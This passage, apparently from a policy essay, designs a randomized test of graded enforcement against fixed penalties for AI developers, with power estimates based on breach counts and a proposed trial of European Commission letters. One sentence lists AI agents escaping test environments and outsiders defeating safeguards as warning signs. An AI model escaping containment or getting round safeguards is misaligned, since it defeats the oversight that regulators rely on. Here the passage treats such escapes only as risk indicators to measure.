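The third record would show whether officials followed the pyramid, since the Dutch inspectors often failed to follow their own scheme. The fourth would catch misunderstandings, but only if an independent interviewer collected the answers and kept them from enforcement staff. The regulator would also need to audit both duties at random and equally often, so that neither treatment looked better just because officials had searched less.

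Six developers would still provide little data. Suppose they commit 24 minor breaches a year between them, and repeat 40 per cent of breaches under one treatment and 20 per cent under the other. By the usual statistical standards, the regulator would need about 80 breaches under each treatment to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which would take nearly seven years. If the rates were 60 per cent and 20 per cent, it would need only about 20 under each, which would take less than two years. Breaches by the same company tend to resemble each other, so the real test would take longer. It could detect a large effect but would probably miss a modest one.

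The test also could not show whether graded enforcement prevents catastrophes. Even if six developers went five years without one, the chance could still be almost 10 per cent per developer per year. The regulator would have to rely on warning signs, such as agents escaping test environments or outsiders defeating a safeguard. Baldwin and Black mention a similar shortcut for pesticides, where officials can measure residues in water without watching every farmer.

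Europe has a larger group for testing the lowest levels of the pyramid. More than 30 companies had avoided the Commission's informal talks by August 2026. The Commission could send formal letters to a randomly chosen half of the next group of companies that don't respond, and another friendly invitation to the rest. Comparing the replies after three months would show whether the threat of a fine made a difference.

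The regulator should publish in advance which results would count against the pyramid, because its supporters could otherwise explain away almost any result. More repeat breaches under graded enforcement would be clear evidence against starting gently. Equal compliance would be harder to interpret. Braithwaite argues that persuasion is cheaper than punishment, so this result would favour the pyramid if graded enforcement also took less of officials' time.

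It would also count against the pyramid if, among equally serious breaches, developers were no more likely to repair them after officials escalated than after officials repeated the same warning. Better attitudes alone should not count as success, since the Australian research found that attitudes could improve without a change in behaviour. If officials rarely escalated when the rules required it, the theory would remain untested, but a legislature would have good reason to choose fixed penalties that officials would impose.

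A good result could also be misleading, because developers would know about the test, and any that preferred gentle regulation would have a reason to behave well under graded enforcement until it became permanent. The regulator could reduce this risk by continuing the random audits for several years after the test and by writing into the law that fixed penalties would return if breaches rose.
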